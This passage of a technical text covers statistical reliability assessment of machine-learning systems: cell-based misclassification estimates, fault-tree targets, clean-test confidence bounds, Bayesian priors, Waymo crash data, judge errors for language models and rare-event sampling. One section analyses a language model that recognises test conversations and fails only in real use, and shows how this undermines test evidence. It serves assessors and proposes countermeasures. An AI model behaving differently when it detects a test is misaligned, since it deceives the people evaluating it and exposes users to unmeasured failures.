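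2. Estimate the operational profile. They used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth hill over each observed point and adds the hills together. The height at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives the probability that the next input falls there.
3. Estimate the chance of misclassification in each cell. They generated random points in the cell and counted how many the network labelled wrongly. If a cell held observed points from both classes, they pessimistically set the chance to 1.
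4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the products. The uncertainty in each estimate carries through to an upper confidence bound on the total.

The third step needs a correct label for every cell, but many cells contain no observed points. For these cells, Dong and colleagues used the network's most frequent answer as the correct one. They assumed the network does better than random guessing in every cell.

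The estimated pmi was 0.004891, with a 97.5 per cent upper bound of 0.004899. A plain average over the cells, ignoring the profile, would have been 0.002982. The profile raised the figure because inputs were most common near the boundary between the two classes, where most of the mistakes occurred.

However, the network's error on ordinary test points was 0.018, nearly four times the estimate. Dong and colleagues took the low error rate in the cells as a sign that the network was robust. But if the test points also followed the operational profile, the test error and the pmi would estimate the same quantity and should be close. The empty cells may explain part of the gap. If the network gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, the method treats that answer as correct and records no errors there. Results from two more artificial data sets fit this explanation:

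| Data set | Cells | Test error | Estimated pmi | Test error ÷ pmi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 62,500 | 0.0800 | 0.0083 | 9.7 |
| Siemens challenge | 62,500 | 0.0180 | 0.0049 | 3.7 |
| Dense | 250,000 | 0.0079 | 0.0052 | 1.5 |

The gap is smallest where the data are dense. Three data sets are too few to establish the cause, and the smoothing in the second step may also contribute. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails in any region where the network does worse than random guessing, and suggest paying people to label inputs there. The very narrow confidence bound does not account for this kind of error, because it covers only uncertainty in the estimates and is calculated as if the assumptions were true.

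### Why images are harder

A point on a square has two coordinates, but a colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. Splitting the range of each coordinate in half would produce 2³⁰⁷² cells, a figure with more than 900 digits. Almost all would be empty, and no computer could test more than a tiny fraction of them.

Dong and colleagues therefore compressed the images with a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to reduce an image to a few numbers and rebuild it from them. They used 8 numbers for handwritten digits and 16 for small photographs of animals and vehicles. They estimated the operational profile in this compressed space, then sampled images, made small random changes to each, and counted the network's mistakes. They averaged the results, giving more weight to images that were more likely under the profile.

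They also compared standard training with adversarial training, in which developers alter the training images to cause the network to make mistakes, so that it learns to resist such changes.

| Images and training | Test error | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, standard | 0.0235 | 0.00047 |
| Digits, adversarial | 0.0212 | 0.00018 |
| Photographs, standard | 0.0854 | 0.3152 |
| Photographs, adversarial | 0.1628 | 0.0968 |

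For the photographs, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the estimated pmi by more than two thirds. A buyer would therefore choose a different network if they looked only at test error than if they looked only at pmi. The better choice depends on how images vary in actual use. The method treats every small change to an image as equally likely, but rain and glare alter images in particular ways. Dong and colleagues accept that natural variation, such as changes in lighting, may need a different distribution. For the digits, the estimated profile was so uneven that a few images had much of the weight, which left the upper bound fairly loose.

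An easier test of the method used a decision tree with only 11 inputs, which helps hospitals decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The estimate agreed with the result of 100,000 plain random samples. This agreement supports the calculation, but it cannot show whether the assumed profile matched the patients who would arrive at a given hospital.

Dong and colleagues doubted that any other method could be as rigorous with weaker assumptions. They may be right, but an analyst who uses a pmi for an image network in a fault tree should state the assumptions alongside it.

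### Deriving a target from a hazard study

A failure probability is of little use until someone decides how low it must be. Analysts can get a target by working through the fault tree in reverse, from a tolerable accident frequency down to the basic events. Suppose the shuttle's operator will accept 0.00005 collisions a year, or one in 20,000 years per vehicle. With 10 pedestrians a year and an independent radar brake that fails 1 time in 100, the detector's miss probability p must satisfy

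10 × p × 0.01 ≤ 0.00005

so p can be at most 0.0005. The detector in the two-route example meets this target on the first route, but its miss probability on the second is four times too high. It would meet the target wherever hard cases make up less than about 4 per cent of the total. The operator could therefore satisfy the target by improving the detector or by restricting where the shuttle runs.

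Dong and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. They simulated the vehicle in a tank, where a network had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the vehicle's docking cage. The mission required the vehicle to find every asset, avoid collisions, keep a safe distance and dock successfully.

To find out how it could fail, they applied HAZOP, the method that overlooked the flaw in the fertiliser plant, to the data passing between the vehicle's software modules. Using HAZOP's list of guide words, they considered what would happen if the object detector's data reached the path planner too late, had the wrong value or did not arrive. A misclassification would produce a wrong value, which could lead to erratic navigation, a collision or a failed inspection. The suggested remedies included acoustic guidance, keeping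 as far away as possible when the network is uncertain, and a minimum reliability for recognising critical objects.

To quantify that last remedy, they linked each cause to its consequences in a chain of events and joined the chains with logic gates to form a fault tree. The misclassification of an asset was at the bottom of the tree, and the loss of a safe distance was at the top. Analysts could then set a tolerable probability for the top event, calculate how reliably the network had to classify assets to meet it, and retrain the network if it fell short.

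Dong and colleagues could not set a numerical target because they had no tolerable probability for the top event. They proposed deriving one from the record of human divers and remote operators of underwater vehicles, but they lacked data on human performance and urged the industry to collect it. French railway law similarly requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones.

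Dong and colleagues measured the network's average precision on test images, a standard score for object detection with a maximum of 1. It was 0.917 across the six objects. Adversarial training reduced this average to 0.854 and the score for the docking cage from 0.911 to 0.715, although the estimated pmi improved. Without a target, nobody can say whether either version was good enough. In a second trial, with a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, adversarial training lowered the average from 0.988 to 0.801. They warned that such a large loss of precision could make the robot less reliable overall.

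The pmi covers only part of what a detector does. Dong and colleagues count one input for each object, the image in which it first comes into view, because later images show nearly the same scene and their errors are not independent. They left for future work how well the network locates objects, tracks them and responds in time. The shuttle's detector might misclassify a pedestrian in the first image and recognise her a tenth of a second later, or recognise her at once and then lose track of her. The detector's pmi could therefore be higher or lower than the miss probability the event tree needs.

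### What counts as one demand on a language model

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, generates text in reply to a request. Zhao, who also worked on the cell method, keeps the older definition of reliability for these models but finds every part of it harder to apply. He compares coin tosses, safety software, image classifiers, autonomous vehicles and language models on ten points that an assessor must settle before calculating anything. For classifiers and language models, they come to roughly this:

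| Consideration | Image classifier | Language model service |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Chance of misclassifying an input | Chance of failure or expected severity per task, or incidents per hour |
| Unit of exposure | One image | One task, perhaps with several exchanges |
| Failure and severity | Wrong class, sometimes weighted by class | From an unresolved request to a privacy breach |
| Oracle | Reference label | Rules, human raters or another model |
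| Random process | Right or wrong each time | Graded outcomes that may depend on earlier ones |
| Dependence | Duplicates, images from one source | Shared users, memory and retrieved documents |
| Operational profile | Images met in use | Users, purposes, languages and histories |
| Local robustness | Small changes to an image | Changes in wording or format |
| Estimate and uncertainty | Sampling and label errors | Also errors from judges, dependence and drift |
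| Lifetime of the claim | Until the model or its inputs change | Also until prompts, filters, documents or judges change |

Zhao's example is a customer-support service that answers questions about bills. One demand could be a single reply or a whole conversation about a disputed bill. If each reply had an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a serious error, a conversation with five replies would have a 4.9 per cent chance of containing at least one. But the customer might notice an error and get the right answer in the next reply. Zhao therefore counts the whole conversation, from the new request until the service answers it, passes it to a human, or reaches a limit on the number of exchanges. The customer may also give up, and the assessor has to decide in advance how to score that.

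The company may want customers with complicated bills passed to a human, so a handoff is not obviously a failure. Zhao cites research by Zhou and colleagues that separated correct answers, incorrect answers and avoided questions across several families of models. The models trained to follow instructions were correct more often, but they avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that sounded plausible. A company that counts avoidance as failure might prefer these models, but one that fears bad advice might not.

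The errors also range in severity from awkward phrasing to wrong advice about a payment, so Zhao grades the outcomes and makes a claim about the serious ones. In his example, these are materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details, and telling customers that a dispute is resolved when it is not. The company will accept the service only if the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the chance of such a failure is below 2.5 per cent. If tests give an estimate of 1.8 per cent and an upper bound of 2.9 per cent, the company should not accept the service on this evidence, although the true rate may be low enough. Zhao invented these numbers to illustrate the decision.

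### When the judge makes mistakes

Someone has to read the conversations and decide which ones failed. Human raters disagree with each other. Companies often use another language model instead because it is cheaper, but such judges can favour longer answers, answers shown in a particular position, or answers written by the same model as the judge. Their mistakes become part of the measured failure rate.

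Let p be the true failure rate, m the share of failures that the judge misses, and a the share of good conversations that it wrongly marks as failures. The measured rate is

measured rate = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × a

Suppose the service fails in 2 conversations out of 1,000, and the judge misses 20 per cent of the failures and wrongly marks 1 per cent of the good conversations as failures. The measured rate is 0.002 × 0.8 + 0.998 × 0.01 = 0.01158, almost six times the true rate. Most of the recorded failures are good conversations, because good conversations far outnumber real failures.

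If the assessor knows both of the judge's error rates, simple algebra recovers the true rate:

p = (measured rate − a) / (1 − m − a)

When failures are rare, a small mistake about the judge's error rate can make the corrected estimate badly wrong. If the judge wrongly marks 1 per cent of good conversations as failures but the assessor assumes 1.1 per cent, the calculation gives about 0.0007, little more than a third of the true rate. Testing more conversations does not help, since the judge would make the same mistakes on those too. Zhao wants experts to check a sample of the judgements, and warns that agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share. The shuttle's detector has a simpler oracle but the same weakness. If the detector misses a man in dark clothes and the people labelling the images overlook him too, the test record will not show the miss.

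### One request in many wordings

A language model may answer one version of a question correctly and another incorrectly even when both mean the same thing, whereas a calculator gives the same answer to "17+25" with or without spaces around the plus sign. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues, who changed only the format of the prompts given to LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, and found differences in accuracy of up to 76 percentage points. An assessor can't tell from this maximum how often real users would choose a format that works badly.

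To include this variation, Zhao adds a second distribution to the operational profile. The profile gives the probability P(d) of each kind of request d, and K(v | d) gives the share of users who would express that request in version v. If q(v) is the chance that the service fails on that version, then

P(failure) = Σ P(d) × K(v | d) × q(v), summed over all requests d and versions v

Here q is a probability because many services generate their answers partly at random, so the same text can produce a good answer once and a bad one the next time. The structure resembles that of the cell method, with a request in place of a cell and its different wordings in place of the points inside it. But the distance between two texts is a poor guide to whether they mean the same thing. Adding "not" to a request barely changes the text but reverses what the customer wants, so someone has to check that each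 new wording still means the same thing. If the test conversations are already a fair sample of how customers write, they include this variation, and counting it again would be a mistake.

### Changing the mix of tasks

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, gave language models a definition of reliability taken from software engineering: the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without failure. If each task succeeds independently with probability θ, the reliability over n tasks is

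R(n) = θⁿ

A model that succeeds on 87 per cent of tasks therefore has only about a 25 per cent chance of completing ten in a row.

The HIP-LLM method divides a model's work into domains, such as coding and reading, and each domain into narrower kinds of task. Results on one kind of reading task inform the estimate for other kinds of reading task, which helps when there are few tests. HIP-LLM then combines the estimates, weighting each by its share of the operational profile. Assessors may disagree about what to assume before testing, so the method uses a range of assumptions and produces a range of answers.

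To see how much the profile mattered, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues varied the mix of two reading tasks. One had yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the other had multiple-choice questions from school exams. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on the first and 55.2 per cent on the second, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0 and 84.0 per cent. Weighting these raw scores by the three mixes they tried gives the following failure rates:

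| Share of exam questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 51.7% | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 41.2% | 15.4% |

The full calculation showed the same pattern, with a large shift for GPT-4o and a small one for Claude. A model with similar scores on every task is less sensitive to errors in the profile, which is useful to a buyer who does not know what users will ask. The size of the shift for GPT-4o needs some caution because the paper's table of scores ranks it last of four models on the exam questions, but the discussion of the fitted curves ranks it second.

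The three mixes were assumptions, not measurements of real use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues started a new session for every task so that one answer could not affect the next. They exclude systems that carry memory between tasks. In their main calculation, they weighted each kind of task by the size of its test set, but they warn that this would be unsuitable for a real deployment. They cite OpenAI's report on how people use ChatGPT as the most comprehensive usage data. A company with a billing service would still need to count its own customers' requests, and count them again when a new tariff changes what people ask about.

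## How much testing a low failure probability requires

The shuttle's event tree assumes that the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. Suppose the operator tests the detector on real pedestrians and it spots every one. This result makes high miss probabilities implausible, and a longer test with no misses would exclude lower ones too, but neither would prove that the probability is zero.

### The bound from a clean test

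If the detector misses each pedestrian with probability p, and the encounters are independent, the chance that it spots all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which a clean test would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

This is the 95 per cent upper confidence bound. A bound of 0.001 requires 2,995 clean encounters, or about 3,000. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the test requires about 4,600. Confidence of 95 per cent means that a detector worse than the bound would pass the test less than 5 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent is not the probability that this detector meets the bound, which also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the test.

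Each shuttle meets 10 pedestrians a year, so a fleet of 100 shuttles takes three years to reach 3,000 encounters. To confirm the collision frequency of 0.0001 a year directly, the same fleet would have to run for 300 years without a collision. The event tree saves most of that time because the operator can test each safeguard separately. The detector has to get through 3,000 encounters without a failure, and the radar brake 300 demands. Multiplying the two resulting bounds by the 10 encounters a year gives the same 0.0001, with at least 90 per cent confidence that both bounds hold. This shorter test is enough only if the two safeguards fail independently.

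A single miss changes the calculation. The operator now needs the value of p at which a test would have a 5 per cent chance of producing no more than one miss:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.74/n

| Misses | Bound | After 3,000 encounters | Encounters needed for 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 0.0010 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 0.0016 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 0.0021 | 6,300 |
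| 5 | 10.51/n | 0.0035 | 10,510 |

The operator should fix the length of the test and the permitted number of misses in advance. Extending a failed test until the bound looks acceptable gives a bad detector extra chances to pass. A short test can also fail a good detector. A detector with a true miss probability of 0.0001, ten times lower than required, has a 26 per cent chance of at least one miss in 3,000 encounters.

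### One failure in a billion hours

For equipment that runs continuously, engineers use a failure rate per hour, and the same reasoning bounds that rate at 3/t after t hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a common requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 computers running in parallel. The requirement is still reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

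Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate should expect after t₀ clean hours:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability of running without failure is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To have an even chance of running for a billion more hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing.

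They then considered whether other evidence could make up for the limits of testing. If a developer's n previous products all met the target and the new one is similar, the chance that the new one will also meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so even after ten successes there is a 1 in 12 chance that it won't. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real program and surroundings. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but they concluded that it would not solve the problem.

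Programmers also repair software when it fails, and reliability growth models use the lengthening intervals between failures to predict the repaired program's reliability. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. The faults that cause failures most often show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them removes less risk.

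In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) extended such a trend to a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. They used data from a program that failed on 98 per cent of inputs after one repair and on 0.08 per cent after six. The model predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. The prediction also assumes that every repair works. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that only another long run without failures would show that it had not. Retraining a network is a repair that carries the same risk, so it requires the same testing.

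Butler and Finelli did find a case in which testing is practical. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to find a failure falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. They thought few real-time systems were like this, but the shuttle's detector comes fairly close, since a computer could play it recorded encounters much faster than they occur on the route. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubts are then whether the test equipment reproduces real conditions and whether the oracle is right. They also denied having set a universal limit on what testing can show, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, saying that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

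### What driverless mileage can show

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, published by the RAND Corporation in 2016, applied the clean-test formula to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars were at least as safe, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would require about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected over that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

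Peter Bishop of Adelard suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, which would require less driving, in a mailing-list reply, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016). His reasoning was that driverless cars would keep their seat belts and airbags. He read from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough, or 10,000 miles each for 100 cars. Crash counts work as evidence about deaths only if a driverless car's crashes are no deadlier than a human driver's.

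Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has now driven almost the distance that RAND calculated. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's safety data, which compare them with human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
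| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With 3 failures, the upper bound is 7.75 divided by the mileage, or 0.029 crashes per million miles. That is about a seventh of the human rate, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The count could be slightly low, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category if it cannot obtain the police report.

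Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to show that its death rate is below the human one, though it may be far below. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would give an upper bound of 1.10 per 100 million, almost exactly the human figure that RAND used. There has been at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car struck him. This death counts because Waymo's comparisons include crashes regardless of fault. If it was the only one, the bound is 1.75 per 100 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) also reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

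Waymo made the comparison itself, and the result depends partly on how it estimated human crash rates. It raised the human injury figures to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police, and it excluded freeways. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also favours Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the institute counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because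 they do not have to publish comparable mileage.

These results measure the whole vehicle, including its brakes, maps and backup sensors. If one sensor misses a pedestrian and another detects her, there is no crash to count. The mileage therefore bounds the crash frequency at the end of an event tree, but an analyst cannot use that bound as the miss probability of a detector inside the tree.

### Starting from a prior belief

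The 3/n bound ignores everything engineers knew before the test. Bayesian inference includes it, in the form of a prior distribution over the possible failure probabilities. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives the standard formula for confidence that the failure probability is at most b:

confidence = P(p ≤ b and n clean tests) / P(n clean tests)

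Few engineers could justify a complete prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the parts they can defend. Its result is the lowest confidence given by any prior consistent with those parts. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applied the method to driverless cars in response to the RAND study.

For the shuttle, suppose engineers can justify 90 per cent confidence that the detector's miss probability is at most 0.0001, but can say nothing about the other 10 per cent. The operator wants 95 per cent confidence that it is at most 0.001. The least favourable prior puts the 90 per cent at exactly 0.0001, the worst value the engineers' belief allows. It puts the other 10 per cent just above 0.001, where the detector is unacceptable but has the best chance of passing unnoticed. After n clean encounters,

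confidence = (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ) / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95 per cent after 830 encounters, little more than a quarter of the original 3,000. The result depends heavily on the starting belief:

| Prior confidence in 0.0001 or better | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows the main objection, that the prior alone can determine the conclusion. An engineer who starts with 95 per cent confidence doesn't need to test anything. Littlewood and Strigini noticed the same problem in 1993. To claim a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for only a thousand, an assessor essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before the test starts.

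The 90 per cent figure therefore needs its own evidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a developer's record, eight similar detectors that all achieved a failure probability of 0.0001 would justify it. But showing that they had done so would take 30,000 failure-free encounters each, or 240,000 in total. That would save about 2,200 encounters in testing the new detector, so it is worthwhile only if the old records already exist.

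Dong and colleagues suggest that their cell-based estimate of misclassification could supply the prior. But on the Siemens challenge, that estimate was only about a quarter of the network's ordinary test error, so a prior based on it might be much too confident. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points to a more promising source, the development and verification records of a car's safety subsystems. In the shuttle, such records could support a strong prior for the radar brake, which engineers designed part by part, but they would provide little evidence about the detector.

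With this method, the assessor can see exactly which belief the conclusion rests on. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the least favourable prior depends on the test results and the claim. An assessor therefore cannot use one pessimistic prior for every claim and set of results. Even with a good prior, testing cannot practically show that a system meets the aircraft requirement. With 90 per cent prior confidence in a failure rate of one in 10 billion hours, showing a rate of one in a billion hours would still take 830 million hours of testing without a failure.

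### Bounds from the training data

Statistical learning theory offers a way to bound a network's error without a separate test. A generalisation bound has the form

true error ≤ training error + f(H, D, δ)

and holds with probability at least 1 − δ. H is the set of all networks that training could have produced, and D is the training data. The extra term f is needed because training chose this network for its good results on those same examples. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed putting such bounds into a hazard analysis and comparing the result with a tolerable hazard rate.

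The simplest version shows why these bounds are usually too loose. For n training examples and a finite number |H| of possible networks,

f = √((ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A fairly small network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^(32,000,000) possible versions, so ln |H| is about 22 million. With a million training images, f is about 3.3. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out. Reducing f to 0.001 would take about 11 trillion images. A test on fresh images avoids this penalty because those images weren't used to choose the network, which is why 3,000 can be enough.

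Newer bounds depend on properties of the particular network, such as how far engineers can compress it or how much they can alter its weights before its performance suffers. Kaindl and Kramer reported in 2020 that a leading compression bound still differed from the measured error by orders of magnitude. But it tended to rank networks in the right order, so they thought such bounds might help developers choose between networks. They also proposed adding training data, especially difficult cases, until the bound was low enough, but acknowledged that this could break the assumption that the training data resemble the conditions of use.

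### When the tests differ from use

The 3/n bound relies on the same assumption about the test encounters. Suppose the operator completes 3,000 clean encounters on the route where 1 per cent of pedestrians appear in hard conditions. Only about 30 of those encounters were hard, so the bound for hard conditions alone is about 3/30, or 0.1. On the route where 20 per cent are hard, the test can therefore show only that the miss probability is below

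0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0208

This is about 20 times the bound for the first route. The detector may be much better than that, but the operator would need more hard encounters to show it.

The encounters must also be independent. Thirty pedestrians who cross on the same foggy morning all test the detector in the same fog, so the results are likely to be correlated. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of encounters by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of 30 and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 encounters provide about as much information as 770 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 0.004.

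Assessors can allow for dependence between tests without knowing its exact strength. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that a conservative assessor who does this with weak prior evidence may eventually become less confident in the program as clean runs accumulate. If failures come in clusters, a program can run cleanly for a long time and still fail often overall. An assessor who cannot rule out clustering may therefore treat a long clean run as evidence of clustered failures rather than of reliability.

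Finally, the detector must stay the same throughout. A fleet of 100 shuttles has about 250 encounters in three months. If the developer retrains the detector every three months, the bound for each version is only 3/250, or 0.012, and never reaches 0.001. Combining the records of different versions requires an argument that each new version is at least as good as the last. A fall in interventions by human test drivers is not enough, since *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* warns that it does not necessarily mean a safer car.

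### A model that can recognise a test

A relay behaves the same in a laboratory as in a power station if the physical conditions match. A language model responds to the content of its input, and test conversations may differ from real ones in their wording or in how neatly they state the problem. If the model detects these differences and changes its behaviour in response, a test record with no failures may be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

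Suppose the billing service from the previous section recognises a share r of its test conversations and never fails in those. In the remaining tests, it fails with the same probability p as it does with real customers. The failure rate in the tests is then

test failure rate = (1 − r) × p

Suppose a model fails with probability p in real use, recognises a fraction r of tests, and never fails a test it recognises. Its failure rate in testing is then p(1 − r). After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the assessor can bound that rate at 0.001, so the bound on p is 0.001/(1 − r). If the model recognises half the tests, the bound on p is 0.002. If it recognises 90 per cent, the bound is 0.01, because only about 300 of the conversations provided information about real use. If it recognises every test, the tests give no bound on p. Recognition does not affect the inference if the model behaves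 the same either way, so an assessor has to measure both how often the model recognises tests and how much its failure rate changes when it does.

Running more tests of the same kind can even reduce confidence. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the service fails in 1 conversation in 10,000, both in tests and in use. The other 10 per cent covers the possibility that it passes every test but fails unacceptably often with customers. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence in the service is

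confidence = (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ) / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1)

The probability that the service is very good, rather than one that recognises every test, falls from 90 per cent to 87 per cent after 3,000 clean tests and to 31 per cent after 30,000. A very good service would probably have failed at least once in 30,000 conversations, whereas one that recognises every test would not. The assessor can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real customers' requests, or can check a random sample of live conversations for failures. Checking live conversations removes the difference between tests and real use, but any failures found will already have affected customers.

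## Estimating failures too rare to see in ordinary tests

A clean test puts an upper limit on a failure probability (3/n after n runs), but an analyst comparing two designs often needs an estimate of the probability itself. That takes far more testing. If a system fails with probability p and analysts run it n times on inputs drawn from its operational profile, they expect n × p failures. Chance variation then gives their estimate a typical error of

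relative error ≈ 1 / √(n × p)

To reduce the error to 10 per cent, analysts therefore need about 100 failures. If the system fails once in a million runs, they need about 100 million runs to see that many. The shuttle in the original event tree hits 1 in 100,000 of the pedestrians who enter its path (0.001 × 0.01), so a developer who simulated the whole vehicle would need 10 million encounters.

Failures this rare matter when people use a system very often. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure in one reply per million would occur 2,500 times a day.

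Plain sampling takes many runs to estimate a rare failure rate because nearly every run uses an input the system handles well. Analysts can get by with fewer runs by testing dangerous inputs more often than they occur in use, by approaching the failure in stages, or by measuring more common events and projecting the trend to rarer ones.

### Testing dangerous inputs more often

In importance sampling, analysts draw test inputs from a distribution q(x) that contains more dangerous cases than the operational profile p(x). They correct for this by counting each failure as p(x)/q(x) of a failure:

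estimated failure probability = (1/n) × Σ O(xᵢ, f(xᵢ)) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Testers need an oracle O, as before, and must be able to calculate both probabilities for every input they test. The result is an estimate with an error range.

Suppose an improved shuttle collides only in dense fog. Fog occurs in 1 in 10,000 encounters, and the shuttle hits the pedestrian in 1 in 100 of those, so the collision probability is one in a million. The developer simulates 20,000 encounters, half of them in fog. Fog is 5,000 times as common in these tests as on the route, so each collision counts as 1/5,000, or 0.0002. The tests produce about 100 collisions, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 0.000001. The error is about 10 per cent, the same as for 100 million simulated encounters with fog as common as on the route.

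Suppose the shuttle has another weakness that the developer has not thought of. In 1 encounter in 10,000, always in clear weather, a child runs out from behind a parked bus, and the shuttle hits 1 in 100 of these children. The true collision probability is then two in a million. But only about one of the 20,000 tests will include such a child, so there is a 99 per cent chance that the tests produce no such collision. The developer will then report one in a million, with an error of 10 per cent, and the results will show no sign of a problem. In the other 1 per cent of cases, a single bus collision counts as 2 and raises the estimate to about 101 in a million. The estimates would average to the true probability over many repetitions, but almost all of them would be too low.

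Driving researchers have reported that this method speeds up testing. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues tested a complete driving system, including its learned perception, in simulated highway traffic. Their evaluation was 2 to 20 times faster than plain sampling. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres, corrected for how often they did so, and reported a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

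These figures alone do not show which method is better. According to *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026), the number of plain runs needed to see even one failure grows as 1/p, where p is the probability of failure. A method that needs roughly the same amount of computation whatever the value of p will therefore show a larger speed-up on a rarer event.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

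Subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001, reaches a rare failure through a chain of commoner events. Let F₁ to F₆ be increasingly severe events, each of which includes the next, with F₆ the failure itself. Then

P(F₆) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F₆ given F₅)

If each factor is 0.1, the product is one in a million. For the shuttle, the severity score could be the shortest distance between the vehicle and the pedestrian during an encounter. The developer would then proceed as follows:

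1. Simulate 1,000 ordinary encounters and keep the 100 in which the shuttle came closest to the pedestrian. The largest distance among these 100 becomes the first threshold.
2. Make small random changes to these 100, such as a slightly faster walk or a later turn of the head, and discard any change that takes the distance back above the threshold. Continue until there are 1,000 encounters within it.
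3. Keep the closest 100 of the new set, which gives a tighter threshold, and repeat.
4. Stop when at least a tenth of the encounters in a stage are collisions, and multiply the fractions from all the stages.

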